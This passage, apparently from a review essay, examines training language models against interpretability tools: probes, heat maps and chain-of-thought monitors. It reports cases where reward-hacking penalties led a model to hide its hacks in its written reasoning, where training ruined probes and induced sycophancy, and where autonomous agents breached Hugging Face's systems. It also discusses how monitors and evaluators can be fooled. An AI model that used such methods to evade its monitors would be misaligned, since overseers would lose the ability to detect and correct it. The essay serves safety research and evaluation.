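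All the versions with a probe reward changed the behaviour, but their effects on the original probe differed. The team ran attempts written by the untrained model through the retrained models and applied the original probe to the new activations. When gradients had passed through the score, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates (chance is 0.5). In the other versions it was still 0.87 to 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

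### Old probes, new probes and frozen models

Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes preserves the ability to detect the behaviour, while Fel and colleagues found that the same kind of training ruined the original probe. These findings are compatible because Libon and colleagues tested new probes. Their refitted linear probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the figures before training. Fel and colleagues tested both original and new probes, and the new probe was much better in every case where they let gradients pass through the probe during training.

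| Behaviour and length of training | Original probe | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Peeking, 150 updates (balanced accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, 50 updates (AUROC) | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, Mistral, 400 updates (AUROC) | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

An AUROC of 0.30 is worse than chance, so after 400 updates the original probe tended to rank harmful answers below harmless ones. Original probes at most other layers had also lost accuracy, so switching layers did not solve the problem. Nonlinear probes outperformed refitted linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and by about as much on models trained without a harm penalty. The information had mostly moved to other directions, as it often did in the Waterbirds experiments, rather than into a nonlinear code.

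A developer who has changed the activations therefore needs to replace the probe, which is fairly easy when labelled texts already exist. But a good score on old texts does not prove that the probe would recognise new forms of the behaviour. A probe can also be weak on other kinds of data even before training. On MASK, where Libon and colleagues measured the improvement in honesty, a linear probe was already weak before training, with an AUROC of only 0.73, and changed little afterwards, scoring 0.69 to 0.72.

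The other apparent disagreement concerns frozen probes. Libon and colleagues found that updated probes reduced harmfulness much more than frozen ones, but when Fel and colleagues revisited the same problem, a frozen copy of the original model gave better results than updated probes. The two studies froze different things. Libon and colleagues froze only the probe, so training could still shift the model's activations to evade it. Fel and colleagues froze the whole model that read the text, so training could not change what that model computed from a given text.

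Fel and colleagues took the entire reward for avoiding harm from the frozen copy and added a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. They computed harm scores from the difference between the copy's average activations on harmful and safe answers. Each token received the discounted harm scores of the tokens after it, so training could discourage an opening that usually led to a harmful answer. The next table compares this reward with the updated probe of Libon and colleagues. For each method, the team selected the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of its general performance and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones.

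| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Other safe prompts answered | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, updated probe as a loss | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen copy as a reward | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Llama, updated probe as a loss | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
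| Llama, frozen copy as a reward | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The reward nearly eliminated harmful answers and kept the original probe useful, but it also increased refusals. Mistral answered only 67% of the safe prompts not used to select the checkpoint, well below the 80% the team had required on those used for selection. The results still somewhat favour the reward over the probe loss, because no strength of the probe loss lowered harmfulness below 0.15 while meeting the requirements for general performance and safe prompts. The team ran each setting only once.

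Freezing the copy was probably not the main reason for the lower harmfulness. On Mistral, a reward based on the model's own changing activations, with the direction refitted after each update, also lowered the harmfulness score to 0.01. After this training, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and the model answered 80% of the safe prompts. Both successful methods used the probe's score as a reward.

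When Fel and colleagues used the original probe, from Libon and colleagues, as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they let gradients pass through the probe, its AUROC fell, whether they kept the probe fixed or refitted it. They also added a loss on the model's own activations to a method that had worked only through the model's output probabilities, and the original probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Refitting a probe therefore helps to change the behaviour, but it does not stop the original probe's AUROC from falling.

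A large rotation of the harmfulness direction does not by itself show that a monitor has failed, so measuring the angle cannot replace testing the old probe. The direction turned by about 50° on Mistral with the frozen copy, where the probe still worked, and by up to 62° with the probe loss, where the probe no longer worked.

Both methods also showed problems during longer training. With the probe loss, the activations grew until many tokens passed a size limit and the training procedure excluded them from the loss. A low loss could then mean that the most unusual activations no longer counted. With the frozen copy, the activations stayed closer to normal, but the answers eventually became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were of little use. Training can't change how a frozen model processes a text, but the model being trained can still learn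 to produce texts that score well for the wrong reasons.

### Sycophancy spread across a dataset

Another experiment by Fel and colleagues is closer to the original explanation penalty because it targeted reliance. It studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Very few individual examples in the preference data looked sycophantic, yet DPO on the whole dataset made models more sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples or penalising individual answers did not prevent this, presumably because each example contributed only a little.

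They instead estimated a direction for sycophancy and penalised its influence on the preference margin, the quantity DPO increases to make a model favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. The penalty discouraged models from using sycophancy to tell the two answers apart, but they could still represent it, and a refitted linear probe could still detect it after training. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the penalty prevented the increase in sycophancy and preserved the other gains from DPO, without any change to the data.

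As with the perfectly confounded Waterbirds data, choosing better examples from the dataset could not solve the problem, so the extra information had to come from a separately estimated direction.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its answer. Written reasoning is therefore another explanation tool, and penalising it raises the same problem as penalising a probe's score.

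Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

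If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The change in vocabulary therefore greatly exaggerates the improvement. A developer who counted suspicious phrases would have thought shortcuts were becoming rare when they were becoming more common.

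Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was not visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But the evidence comes from a small run that Google analysed afterwards rather than from an experiment designed for the purpose.

The result agrees with OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalising "bad thoughts" failed to stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. In the activation experiments, refitting a linear probe usually recovered the lost information. There is no equivalent step for reasoning that no longer mentions a shortcut, so the developer would have to look for the shortcut in the model's actions or activations.

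## How a clean explanation can mislead an evaluator

A developer who runs the retraining loop knows how many rounds it took and what the tool flagged. The person who decides whether to use the model, such as a hospital's head of radiology or a regulator, may see only the final explanation. How much this evaluator can infer from a clean explanation depends on how the model came to have it.

### What a pass means after retraining

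Suppose, in a made-up example, that half of all newly trained models rely on a spurious feature, and that an explanation tool flags 90% of those models and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 500 do not rely on the feature and the tool flags none of them. It flags 450 of the other 500 and misses 50. An unflagged model therefore has a 500/550, or 91%, chance of not relying on the feature.

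Now the developers of the 450 flagged models start retraining. Each round truly fixes a model with probability 0.2, merely hides the feature from the tool with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the model flagged. The developers stop at the first clean explanation. To pass in round n, a model must first stay flagged for n − 1 rounds, so

P(fixed in round n) = 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.2

P(hidden in round n) = 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.1

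Each round of retraining is twice as likely to fix the model as to hide the feature, so a model that passes has only a 67% chance of being fixed. More rounds raise the chance of a pass from 30% after one round to 83% after five and 97% after ten, but they do not change the 67%.

This calculation doesn't use the tool's 90% detection rate because that rate applies to models that nobody had trained against the tool. Here, retraining continues until the tool stops flagging the model, so the tool misses any final model that still relies on the feature, and running it again adds no information.

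| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models | 500 | 800 |
| Faulty models that the tool flags | 450 | 0 |
| Faulty models that the tool misses | 50 | 200 |
| Probability that an unflagged model is sound | 91% | 80% |

Retraining made 300 more models sound, but it also quadrupled the number of faulty models that the tool misses. The 80% applies to an evaluator who does not know whether a particular model was retrained. An evaluator who knows that it was should use 67%.

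The number of rounds does matter if the chances change from one round to the next. If developers try the most promising corrections first, the probability of a real fix might fall to 0.05 by the sixth round while the probability of hiding the feature stays at 0.1. A model that passes in that round would have only a 33% chance of being fixed. An evaluator therefore has good reason to ask how many rounds the developers ran.

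The ratio of 0.2 to 0.1 matters most, and nobody knows its real value. *When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly divides language models into good ones, detectably bad ones and undetectably bad ones. It starts by assuming that training favours neither the good models nor the undetectably bad ones. In the example above, the 450 flagged models would then split in the original ratio of 500 to 50, and a model that passed would still have a 91% chance of being good. The post suggests estimating the true ratio by training against some detectors and testing with others, but cautions that the result may not carry over to faults that none of the detectors measure.

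Throwing flagged models away has a different effect from retraining them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, another Alignment Forum post, describes a developer who discards each flagged model and trains a new one with a different, randomly chosen method. If the new models come from the same mixture as the old ones, an unflagged model in the example is still 91% likely to be sound, however many the developer discarded. Repeated testing is therefore harmless unless the developer keeps adjusting a faulty model until the tool stops flagging it.

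### What a second tool adds

The evaluator can recover some information with a tool that played no part in the loop. The calculation is easiest with odds, the form that *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses in its reply to the argument about discarding models:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of sound models / pass rate of faulty models)

After the loop, the odds that a model is fixed are 2 to 1. Suppose the second tool flags 90% of the models whose fault is hidden from the first tool, and again raises no false alarms. A pass then multiplies the odds by 1/0.1 = 10, which gives 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. If the second tool shares most of the first tool's blind spots and flags only 20% of the hidden faults, a pass multiplies the odds by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the probability rises only from 67% to 71%. Integrated gradients would probably have this weakness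 as a second tool if the model had been retrained with a penalty on input gradients.

The second tool is useful only while the developer doesn't use it in training. If the developer retrains the model until neither tool flags a problem, the odds that the model is fixed depend on how often a round of retraining fixes it and how often a round hides the feature from both tools.

A monitor can become less accurate even if it wasn't used in training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes a small experiment that trained a language model against one monitor and measured how well others still distinguished cheating from honest work. In one run, the AUROC of an unused monitor fell from 0.996 to 0.810, partly because honest answers had also begun to look suspicious. The experiment used one model and one type of task, and the effect varied widely between monitors. More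 often, unused monitors gave cheating lower scores but could still rank it above honest work. An evaluator can correct for that by resetting the threshold, but this requires some outputs from the retrained model that are already known to be honest or cheating.

### How people used heat maps to judge models

These calculations assume that the evaluator rejects a model whenever the tool reveals a fault. Adebayo and colleagues tested this assumption in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for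 sale.

The first of the five conditions used a normal model. The second used a model trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles. The third used a model trained on random labels, and the fourth used a model whose last layer had been reset to random values. In the fifth, the normal model classified breeds that were not in its training data. The heat maps came from input gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

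| Heat map | Normal model, median (mean) | Background model, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With input gradients and SmoothGrad, participants clearly preferred the normal model, but some still recommended the faulty model, which relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the faulty model had a slightly higher average.

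Participants rejected the other faulty models much more firmly, mostly because the predictions were wrong. The random-label model had median ratings of 1 or 2. Anyone who knows dogs can spot a beagle labelled as a pug without a heat map. The background model's predictions, however, would usually be right, because the team tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds as in training. For every type of heat map, most participants said that it did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many were apparently unwilling to reject a model on that evidence alone when its predictions were correct.

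A successful retraining loop removes even this warning. The heat map now highlights the dog, and the predictions are still correct on ordinary test images, so both clues that participants used favour approving the model. The results might differ for other tasks. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may rely less on predictions when they know little about the subject. An administrator who cannot read X-rays, for example, would have to depend more on the heat map or on reported accuracy.

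### When the developer has an interest in the verdict

Everyone in these examples wanted to know the truth. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative contexts, such as debugging one's own model, from adversarial ones, where the person supplying the explanation does not share that aim. Their standard example of an adversarial context is a bank that has refused a loan and must explain the decision to a customer who may contest it. The bank benefits from an explanation that is hard to challenge.

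Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank can mislead without lying. A complicated model has no uniquely correct explanation, so the bank can choose a convenient one from many that are defensible. Explanation methods often disagree. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction of one person's income, SHAP gave a large score to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest to capital gains. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. On a standard credit dataset, a single counterfactual method could produce more than 100 different explanations for each applicant.

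The settings also affect the explanation. LIME's results depend on how many altered copies of the input it uses and how heavily it weights those close to the original. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group, which whoever runs it can choose. Suppose a bank's score is income plus a neighbourhood rating, and an applicant has an income of 3 and a rating of 1. For a sum like this, SHAP gives each feature a contribution equal to the applicant's value minus the group's average.

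| Reference group | Average income | Average rating | Attribution to income | Attribution to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's neighbours | 5 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| All customers | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

Both rows are correct, but they answer different questions. A bank that expects a complaint about discrimination would prefer to report the first.

The developer can also choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on data about diabetes patients. The two agreed on 94% of test predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of this freedom for a set of almost equally accurate models. The measure is 0 if at least one feature ranks among the most important in every model, and 1 if no feature consistently ranks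 that high. At 1, a developer can find a model to support any claim about which features matter, without losing accuracy.

A developer can spoil a test just by choosing which genuine results to show. In the invented example, each faulty model had a 10% chance of a clean explanation. If the developer tries ten combinations of method and settings with independent results, at least one explanation will be clean for 65% of faulty models (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the evaluator sees only the cleanest one, the probability that a model is sound, given that it was never retrained and wasn't flagged, falls from 91% to 61%. Real methods share many errors, so ten attempts would probably reduce that probability by less.

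The developer also chooses when to stop the retraining loop, and can end it at whichever round produces the best-looking explanations, even if the next round would have brought the feature back. When Ross and colleagues penalised each explanation in turn, the grey squares reappeared in some explanations in the last round, so a developer who had stopped earlier could have shown a clean set.

Developers can also retrain a model to make its explanations look harmless, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

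Even when explanation methods disagree, a developer may not be able to find a clean explanation for every faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues tried 15 methods on the bird-and-dog classifier when it relied almost entirely on backgrounds, and all 15 highlighted the backgrounds. Bordt and colleagues studied explanations of individual decisions based on tables of personal data. A developer who must show heat maps for hundreds of randomly chosen X-rays has less freedom to pick a favourable explanation than a bank explaining one refusal.

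### What the evaluator can do

Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner ignore the supplied explanations and test the model directly. To check that an explanation is related to the model at all, the examiner must be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, and with that access the examiner can look for the problem without using the explanation.

An evaluator can test whether a model relies on a known spurious feature by changing that feature and keeping everything else the same. Suppose adding or removing a chest drain still changes 10% of a classifier's diagnoses. With 30 pairs of X-rays, the evaluator has a 96% chance of seeing at least one change. Careless editing can also change a diagnosis, so the evaluator should make similar edits to an irrelevant part of the image for comparison. If the developer trained the model on edited images, it may have learned to handle the edits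 rather than to ignore real drains, so real X-rays of untreated patients are a better test.

This answers most of the objection when the evaluator knows what to change. It helps less with spurious features nobody has thought of, where an explanation may at least suggest something to test.

An evaluator who still wants an explanation can choose the method, the settings and the examples. The evaluator's choice is no more correct than the developer's, as Bordt and colleagues would point out, but the evaluator can learn something without a uniquely correct explanation. In the calculation with ten attempts, the harm came from choosing the explanation because it was clean. An evaluator who chooses the method before seeing any results avoids this problem, although the developer may still have chosen the model for its explanations.

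If the evaluator keeps its method secret until the verdict, the developer can't train against it. Secrecy protects less when the developer can resubmit a model after each failure, because every verdict is a clue about what the evaluator measures. Secrecy also makes a verdict harder to contest. The evaluator could reduce both problems by limiting submissions, publishing the method after the verdict, and using a different one for the next model.

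The evaluator must also decide what to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies cases where a language model lists the factors behind its answer and an auditor can check only some of them. If the auditor checks only what the explanation reports, leaving a factor out lets it escape scrutiny. The paper finds that choosing a few checks independently of the report removes this incentive to omit factors, without a larger budget. Suppose a company gains 1 unit by hiding a factor and loses 30 if the factor is discovered. A 5% chance that a check reveals the factor makes hiding it unprofitable, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 units, more than the 1 unit gained.

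An evaluator with access to the weights can run the model instead of relying on the developer's reports. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much such access helps in different audits. In one, which used 1,500 small classifiers trained by the team, an auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response to an input or its response to a different one. With only the predicted classes, the auditor's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power the auditor had. On average, it rose by 0.08 with the classifier's raw score and by another 0.11 with its internal activations.

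Internal access mattered much less when the auditor was measuring the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor had enough computing power to use them. Measuring how a drain changes a diagnosis also means comparing outputs. If the same pattern holds, an evaluator who can already query the real model should ask for more X-rays before asking for the weights.

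Access to a model's internals can also give evaluators false confidence. When Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in language models, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data but only 0.67 on other kinds.

Evaluators may get much less access than these replies assume. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

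### What laws and audit rules require

European law had not settled what counts as an adequate explanation when Bordt and colleagues reviewed it in 2022. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding as the articles are. The draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but did not specify what this meant technically. A company could therefore choose an explanation method without clearly breaking either set of rules.

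*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* reports that the AI Act, which became law in 2024, and related European laws increasingly require external assessments of high-risk systems. Such an assessment addresses the problem only if the assessor can test the model, not just review the company's explanation.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) looked for rules against a similar kind of selection, in which a developer trains many equally accurate models and reports the one with the most convenient results. They examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in areas such as insurance, hiring, credit and criminal justice. Every area required some documentation. In most, regulators or courts could ask to test the model, and most allowed requests for training data or code. None required developers to commit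 in advance to a plan for choosing the model. People reviewed the results of the survey's initial search, but a language model ran that search and may have missed some rules.

Chou and colleagues recommend such a commitment, called pre-registration, for one-off analyses such as expert evidence in court. Drug trials already use it. For models that change continuously, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that reviewers of a disputed decision can examine the version that made it.

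Before the first round of retraining, the developer could record the explanation method, its settings, the test images and the maximum number of rounds, then keep the model from every round. The evaluator could run a second tool on both the original flagged model and the final one. If the tool detects the drain in the original but not in the final model, the clean result is more informative, because the tool could detect the drain before retraining. If it misses the drain in both, its failure to find the drain in the final model means little.

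## Whether interpretability tools should be kept out of training

A developer can use a second tool to check the result of a retraining loop only if they have not trained against that tool too. Developers of large language models therefore have to decide whether to keep all interpretability tools out of training or only some.

In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued for keeping all interpretability tools out of training and called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes the central passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz's rule is to train a model only on its final output, never on how it arrived at that output or on what an analysis of the process reveals. He argues that otherwise the model learns to defeat the analysis, and developers can no longer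 see misbehaviour when they most need to.

The argument returned in February 2026, when Goodfire raised $150 million and *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposed using interpretability tools to steer training. When *themanxloiner's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the funding was a big deal, Habryka replied that a company was now built around measuring misalignment and training against the measurement, and that this would probably make interpretability harder.

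The critics' case combines three claims:

1. Training on a tool's readings makes the tool worse at detecting misbehaviour.
2. Developers have no adequate replacement for a tool they have spoiled in this way.
3. If the method improves models, developers will adopt it without first showing that their other tools still work.

If the method degrades interpretability tools that have no replacement, developers should not use it on an important model. That alone is no reason to stop researching it. The objection to research depends on the claim that research leads to adoption, because a small experiment does little harm unless someone later trains an important model the same way.

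### Whether training spoils the tool

The experiments on language models support this claim mainly for methods that pass gradients through the probe. When the probe's score served only as a reward, the original probe stayed fairly accurate.

williawa (2026), in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, builds a defence of the method on this difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are merely harder to detect. williawa agrees, but argues that the proportions can vary greatly between methods. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 must be honest, so reinforcement learning mostly rewards honesty. If gradients pass through the probe instead, training can rotate a single direction in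 the activations, which is much easier than changing a behaviour that depends on the whole network.

This argument describes the start of training better than the end. Suppose that 15 of the 16 unflagged attempts are honest and one is undetected cheating. If all 16 earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 15 to 1. But models often cheat because the task is hard. If honest attempts succeed one time in five and undetected cheating always succeeds, three honest attempts and one dishonest attempt succeed. In a simple model where each round copies the successes of the last, the ratio of honest attempts to undetected cheating falls to 3 to 1 after one round and 0.6 to 1 after two.

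The model therefore has to be able to find honest solutions. The Countdown task had an easy honest solution, so it is weak evidence about training on problems that a model can rarely solve honestly. williawa also concedes that the argument probably fails for a superintelligence that actively reasons about how to subvert the probe.

Mowshowitz's alternative doesn't reliably protect the tools either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training only on outputs can make a model's written reasoning misleading. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Because the answer follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces both. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that general deception probes, which read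 a model's activations, also became much less accurate during ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task, even with no probe in the reward. Developers therefore need to retest their tools after any substantial training, whether or not that training used them.

### Working with gradient descent

McGrath's essay accepts that crude versions of the method fail. Its main principle is not to fight gradient descent. In one example, a model trains on text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate, and so learns both maths and pirate talk. To separate the two, the team uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢₜ at token t. If gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations at that token, the score of feature i is

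Aᵢ = average over t of fᵢₜ ⟨gₜ, dᵢ⟩

A large score, positive or negative, indicates that training on this text would strongly affect that feature. The developer can then choose what the model should learn from the text. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the model learns another way to represent pirate talk, much as Fel and colleagues' linear model rebuilt a feature after projection. McGrath writes that other algorithms allow this kind of choice, and names gradient routing, which confines updates to chosen parts of a network, as one inspiration.

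The principle makes sense when the data allow more than one good solution, as the perfectly confounded bird photographs did. If the model can do almost as well without the unwanted solution, the developer only has to make that solution slightly harder to reach than the wanted one. But when pirate talk is the only way to predict the text well, training will keep pushing the model towards it.

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* examines whether choosing among parts of a gradient avoids Mowshowitz's objection. According to one reply there, it does so only if the developer can correctly interpret every part; otherwise, training pressure moves the unwanted behaviour into the parts nobody understands.

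Training a model against any incomplete interpretability tool risks teaching the model to hide features from the tool. The size of this risk depends on what the tool measures. Hiding a feature makes the model perform worse if the tool measures it in the form that the rest of the network needs for its task. But if the tool measures a direction that merely accompanies the behaviour, the model can change that direction with almost no loss in performance.

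Tools that explain more of a network should make it harder for a model to hide what it is doing. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in one open language model have one main job. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. The estimate also describes a model that nobody had trained against the labels for those jobs. A neuron with one clear job now could take on another if training rewarded the model for misleading its observer.

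### Rewards that cannot reshape beliefs

Byrnes thinks Mowshowitz's argument is correct for language models, unless a tool is so good that it can detect every problematic thought. But Byrnes also thinks the human brain uses a version of the forbidden technique. People can feel distress just because they believe a distant friend is suffering. Their reward system must therefore respond to particular activations inside a learned model of the world, which is roughly what a probe does.

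A person could escape the distress by no longer representing the friend's suffering. According to Byrnes, the brain does not directly learn to do this because prediction errors update beliefs, while rewards update desires. In a simplified model, let b be the activations that represent a plan, and let ⟨w, b⟩ be how much the person wants to carry it out. The probe reads b, but the reward changes only w, so the reward can make the person prefer other plans but can't change the probe's output for the same plan. Freezing the encoder in the Waterbirds experiments protected the original probe for the same reason.

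Byrnes later acknowledged that if the beliefs already include a way to deceive without triggering the probe, or one arises by chance, the reward will make the person choose it more often. Separate updates therefore stop the reward from directly building a hidden code, but they don't stop it from favouring one that already exists. The undetected cheating in the 32-attempt example would spread the same way. Byrnes also says that human compassion is less reliable than this account might suggest.

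williawa ranks four versions of the technique from worst to best: passing gradients through the probe, using its score as a reward, computing that reward on a frozen copy of the model, and separating beliefs from desires as Byrnes proposes. The ranking fits the experiments on gradients and rewards. The evidence that a frozen copy improves on an ordinary probe reward is weaker, because the two did about equally well on Mistral. Nobody has an obvious way to build the last version into a language model, whose parameters do not divide into beliefs and desires.

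### What developers could keep in reserve

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes a February 2026 argument by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, that research on using a model's internals in training is reasonable. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning.) All alignment training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Internals may also reveal things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

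Bronson Schoen replied that the important difference is what the developer can still check after training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and then the activations that produced it. After training on the activations, the developer has no earlier stage left to check, so if the bad signs disappear, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide them.

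This answers Nanda's comparison well, but it treats all internal tools as if they were a single tool. Nanda responded that if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes may still work, and if all probes fail, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) may still work. In DINOv2, linear erasure defeated linear probes but not nonlinear ones, which supports the first point. But training against one monitor can weaken others, so developers must measure how independent their reserved tools are of the ones they train against.

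Goodfire proposes a similar division. Developers would train with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because these have to run constantly during training. They would save slower tools for testing, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model for a long time. McGrath acknowledges that these tools may share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which would limit how different they can be, and calls the proposed solutions hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively.

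Nanda is more worried about methods that regularly retrain the probe, because they might produce models whose internals no probe can easily read. The results so far are mixed. Frequent retraining of the probe led to an encoding that linear probes missed in Fel and colleagues' toy network, but not in the language models.

Nanda also doubts that interpretability is a valuable test yet, and says researchers have not shown internals to be important for much beyond detecting misuse. Developers do use internals to assess models, however. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes a section on the model's internals, with tests that suppress its representations of being evaluated. Including these tests doesn't show how much their results influenced the decision to release the model. Goodfire traces the plan to use interpretability as a test set to *The Urgency of Interpretability*,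 an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* suggests, as another safeguard, that developers evaluate the version of the model from before the interpretability training and publish it alongside the new one. This keeps the training from affecting what the tools show about the older version, but it can't rule out problems that appear later. The safeguard works best if the interpretability training is brief and comes last.

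Developers can also use a tool to find the cause of a problem without putting its readings into the loss or reward. In the method described in a comment on the post by williawa, the developer stops training if a measure of reward hacking rises, finds the tasks that the model has learned to cheat on, repairs them and restarts from an earlier version. The model is then not rewarded for hiding from the tool, but a developer who repeats this until the tool finds nothing still needs a separate test.

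### Whether developers will adopt it

Schoen expects AI companies to use any profitable method unless somebody has proved that it hides misbehaviour, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on the method's critics. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test whether a method hides misbehaviour, even if Goodfire did not. They would also have to show that the method had failed at its purpose, or that the tools it damaged were useful.

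McGrath told Habryka that he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only after finding a strong way to keep the tools used in training separate from those used in testing. He also thought leading AI companies were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers, because there are few of them, they would want exclusive rights, and they could easily copy the technology. But he did not rule them out, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or a training method that met its standards. Habryka thought a leading company was more likely to buy Goodfire, and that adding a probe's score to the reward late in training would not be difficult.

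Habryka's concern has since become more plausible. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI did not buy Goodfire, but in November it signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs, for debugging and alignment.

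That is not evidence that OpenAI trains on Goodfire's probes. But debugging differs from an independent final test, especially since Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

The industry's stated norms mostly concern written reasoning. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that, all else equal, developers avoid training models to make their reasoning "look nice". OpenAI had earlier proposed training only against monitors that cannot see the reasoning, and neither recommendation covers activations.

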